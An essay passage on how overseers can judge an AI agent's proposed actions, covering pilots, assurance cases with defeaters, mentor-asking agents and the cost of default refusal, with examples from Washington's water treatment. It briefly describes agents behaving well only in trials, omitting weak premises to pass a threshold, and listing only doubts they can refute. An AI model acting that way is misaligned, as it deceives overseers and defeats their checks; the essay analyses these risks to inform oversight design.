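The value of a pilot depends mostly on *m*, which is hard to know. A pilot can easily miss rare harms. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 uses, a pilot of 100 uses has a 90 percent chance of missing it. Such a pilot is worth about −1, no better than acting at once.

No practical pilot is long enough to test for very rare failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of critical systems in commercial aircraft, which should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing one system for that long would take around 115,000 years. Regulators still certify aircraft because they have other reasons to believe that the design contains few or no critical faults. Given such reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a period without failures can justify confidence in a further period about ten times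 as long. At first, the regulator needs assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months, and 10,000 hours of testing might be enough for that. Experience with those aircraft then supports wider use.

An overseer could extend an agent's permissions in the same way. But the initial confidence must come from the case for the action, and the method assumes that later hours resemble earlier ones. Some harms appear only at full scale, for example when fraudsters ignore a rule that affects one customer in a hundred but adapt once it affects everybody.

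A pilot that ends too soon misses delayed harms and delayed benefits. On 1 June 2004, Washington's water utility began adding the corrosion inhibitor orthophosphate to one zone of its network. The zone's water did not mix with the rest, but its pipes were of the same kinds. EPA reports that within two months bacterial counts had risen at several sites, and about a third of the samples from fire hydrants contained more iron. Experts had expected these early effects. Lead had not yet fallen, and they thought a measurable drop might take more than six months, or even a year.

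EPA still approved the treatment for the whole city on 3 August. The pilot had tested for side effects, and the evidence for the benefit came from elsewhere, including a neighbouring utility that used the same inhibitor on water from the same river. The decision seems reasonable, since waiting would have prolonged the high lead levels. EPA also required monthly measurements at 25 or more additional places, so the trial effectively continued while the whole city received the treatment.

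A pilot of an AI agent has a further weakness that a pilot of a chemical doesn't, because an agent that can tell a trial from real use may behave well only in the trial. If every possible failure were of this kind, *m* would be 1 and the pilot would be worth −2, which is worse than acting at once because the overseer would spend resources on a test that reveals nothing. When the proposal is a fixed thing, such as a dose of a chemical or a finished program, other people can run the pilot without the agent, but when the proposal is to let the agent run something, the overseer also needs to test the agent's later conduct. The overseer can make the trial hard to distinguish from real use, but the closer it comes to real use, the more harm a failure in it can do.

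### Recording what remains in doubt

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and medical devices also have to act on premises they cannot settle. Many write an *assurance case*, a structured argument and supporting evidence that a system has some critical property. An assurance case for safety is also called a *safety case*.

*Eliminative argumentation* is a way of building such a case. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein base it on Francis Bacon's idea that a claim gains support as people eliminate reasons to doubt it. In their view, a successful test supports a claim only if it removes a particular doubt.

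Their example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and logs of people using the keypad show no errors. This leaves six possible defeaters:

| Reason for doubt | Eliminated? |
|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an old version of the design | Yes |
| The review process was poor | Yes |
| The logs are inaccurate | Yes |
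| There were too few trials to reveal an ambiguity | Yes |
| The people in the trials were not typical users | No |
| The conditions in the trials were not typical | No |

Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, or "four out of six". This isn't a 67 percent probability, and an overseer can't compare it with a threshold. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each eliminated doubt adds. The two remaining doubts are more useful than the count because they show the overseer what to test next, in this case through a trial with, for example, tired nurses on a dark ward.

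Bloomfield and Rushby's method, first described in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), is stricter. It requires every step of the argument to be deductive, so an engineer who argues that a system is safe because each hazard is under control must also claim that the list of hazards is complete. The evidence might be that the engineers carefully followed an accepted method of searching for hazards, but a careful search can still miss a hazard that nobody understands yet.

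Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Under the procedure in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), that part of the argument and the main claim then count as unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the engineers have to change the argument or the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and accept it as a *residual risk*. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the reasons stay on record for later reviewers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same procedure to advanced AI systems and suggests how to decide which doubts to investigate first.

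An assurance case could have helped with the disinfectant, because the mere suspicion that chloramine affects lead pipes would have blocked approval until somebody tested the pipes or explained why the risk was negligible. But somebody would still have had to think of lead, and a critic with enough vague doubts could block any proposal. When the engineers decide which doubts are small enough to accept, they are again weighing probabilities against losses.

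Calculating an overall probability from such a case is risky. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two methods, multiplying the probabilities of the premises and adding up the doubts, and note that with either one, deleting part of the argument raises the result. The disinfectant case had an 87 percent chance of being right, given the evidence assumed earlier. Without the weak premise that nothing else would change, the figure would be 97 percent. An agent could thus raise its case above a threshold of 90.9 percent by leaving out the least certain premise. To prevent this, Bloomfield and Rushby first check that the argument is deductive, which it no longer is if a necessary premise is missing. They also stress that the numbers mean little in absolute terms and are better for comparing arguments. They cite Graydon and Holloway, who studied twelve other methods for calculating confidence in such cases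 and got implausible results from all of them when they varied the original examples.

### Cases written to win approval

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved, so they may look mainly for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was virtually worthless as a safety tool.

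The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2014) argues in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list, that confirmation bias leads to incorrect safety cases, and says that most of the published ones she has seen are incorrect. She had studied safety cases after advising the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people proposed them as a remedy. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that a case free of this bias may be impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some other objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but they consider the one about confirmation bias credible.

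Defeaters are partly a response to this criticism. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts deliberately and investigate them vigorously. That should help if the developers are sincere, but an agent that writes its own list of doubts can choose ones it can refute. An overseer who reads that the agent has answered all fifty objections on its list may become more confident without having learned anything about any objection left off the list. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the systematic use of defeaters is new and needs further evaluation.

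A decision is safer when it is questioned by people who have different knowledge and could be harmed by it. In spring 2004 a panel of independent experts recommended that Washington use a form of orthophosphate that contains zinc, because one member knew it better. EPA approved it for the pilot. Then Arlington County, which buys water from the same aqueduct, warned that its wastewater plant might not cope with the extra zinc. EPA switched to the form without zinc before the pilot began, since the data suggested that both would work equally well.

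### Agents that ask a mentor

An agent can also hand difficult decisions to a person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a *mentor*, a human or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose actions on the agent's behalf. The agent receives rewards and considers many models of the world, whose probabilities it updates as it learns. At each step it does the following:

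1. It takes its most probable models until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95 percent.
2. It rates each plan by the lowest reward that any of these models predicts, and finds the plan with the best rating.
3. It picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do.
4. It lets the mentor choose if the mentor's figure beats the best rating by more than a random margin. It also does so if the best rating is zero, which means that every plan goes as badly as possible in at least one plausible model.

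Suppose such an agent must choose between chlorine and chloramine for Washington, and rates plans from 0 to 1. It gives a 90 percent probability to a model in which chloramine is harmless, and 10 percent to one in which chlorine has been keeping lead in the pipes. Chlorine is worth 0.5 in both models. Chloramine is worth 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. If β is 85 percent, the agent considers only the first model and switches to chloramine. If β is 95 percent, it considers both, rates chloramine at 0 and keeps chlorine.

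But it may still ask its mentor to decide. If it is sure that its mentor would switch, and the random margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, it will hand over the decision about 13.5 percent of the time. If the mentor were one of the engineers of 2000, they would choose chloramine.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if some event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody can describe the event in advance. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has not happened, no observation can tell this model from the true one. The agent therefore keeps taking it seriously and avoids the event. The probability that the agent causes the event by its own choice is at most

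(1 − β)/*w*,

where *w* is the probability the agent gave this gloomy model at the start. If *w* is one in a million, β has to be 99.999999 percent to bring the limit down to 1 percent. An agent that considers so many models may find something wrong with almost every plan. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, though they also suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make *w* much larger.

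The agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and it asks less and less often, but there is no limit on how long this takes. The results also assume that the models the agent considers include the true model of the world and a correct model of the mentor. A computer could run the agent only with very simple models.

Above all, the guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. When a familiar action is available, the mentor has an easier task than an overseer, because the mentor can choose that action without judging the agent's arguments. But a mentor considering a new action faces the same untested causal claims, forecasts and possible omissions as everyone else. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor supervising an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have thought of it alone.

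Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so no later success can make up for a disaster. They show that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still become almost as safe as the mentor. In a later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in situations that resemble ones it has asked about and asks in the others. This depends on measuring the right resemblance, which was also the difficulty in applying Fairfax County's experience to Washington.

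### The cost of refusing

*Refusal by default* means rejecting every action whose case remains unsettled. This removes the agent's incentive to confuse the judge, because the action is refused if the judge ends up confused. But the overseer also rejects good actions whose cases can't be settled.

Suppose an overseer receives 100 proposals like the one in the pilot example, each with a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and a 90 percent chance of success. Approving them all has an expected value of −100, so refusing them all is better. But refusal gives up about 90 actions that would have worked, and piloting each proposal would raise the expected value to 300 even if the pilots missed half of the failures. If the loss were only 20, approving them all without a pilot would have an expected value of 700. Refusing by default therefore makes sense when the possible loss is many times the gain and no good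 test exists, but it is wasteful when people could quickly detect and reverse a failure.

Refusing can also do harm. An agent that controls the pump of a water tank can't just stop, because the tank would run dry. Suppose refusing causes a loss of 2 in the pilot example. Success is then 12 better than refusing and failure is 98 worse, so the required probability of success falls from 90.9 to 89.1 percent. The overseer should now approve the action if its probability of success is 90 percent, although the case for it has not changed.

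Overseers may easily overlook the benefits lost when they refuse an action, because there is no record of what it would have achieved, whereas a harmful action leaves victims. They can reduce this loss by stating, with each refusal, what evidence would change their decision.
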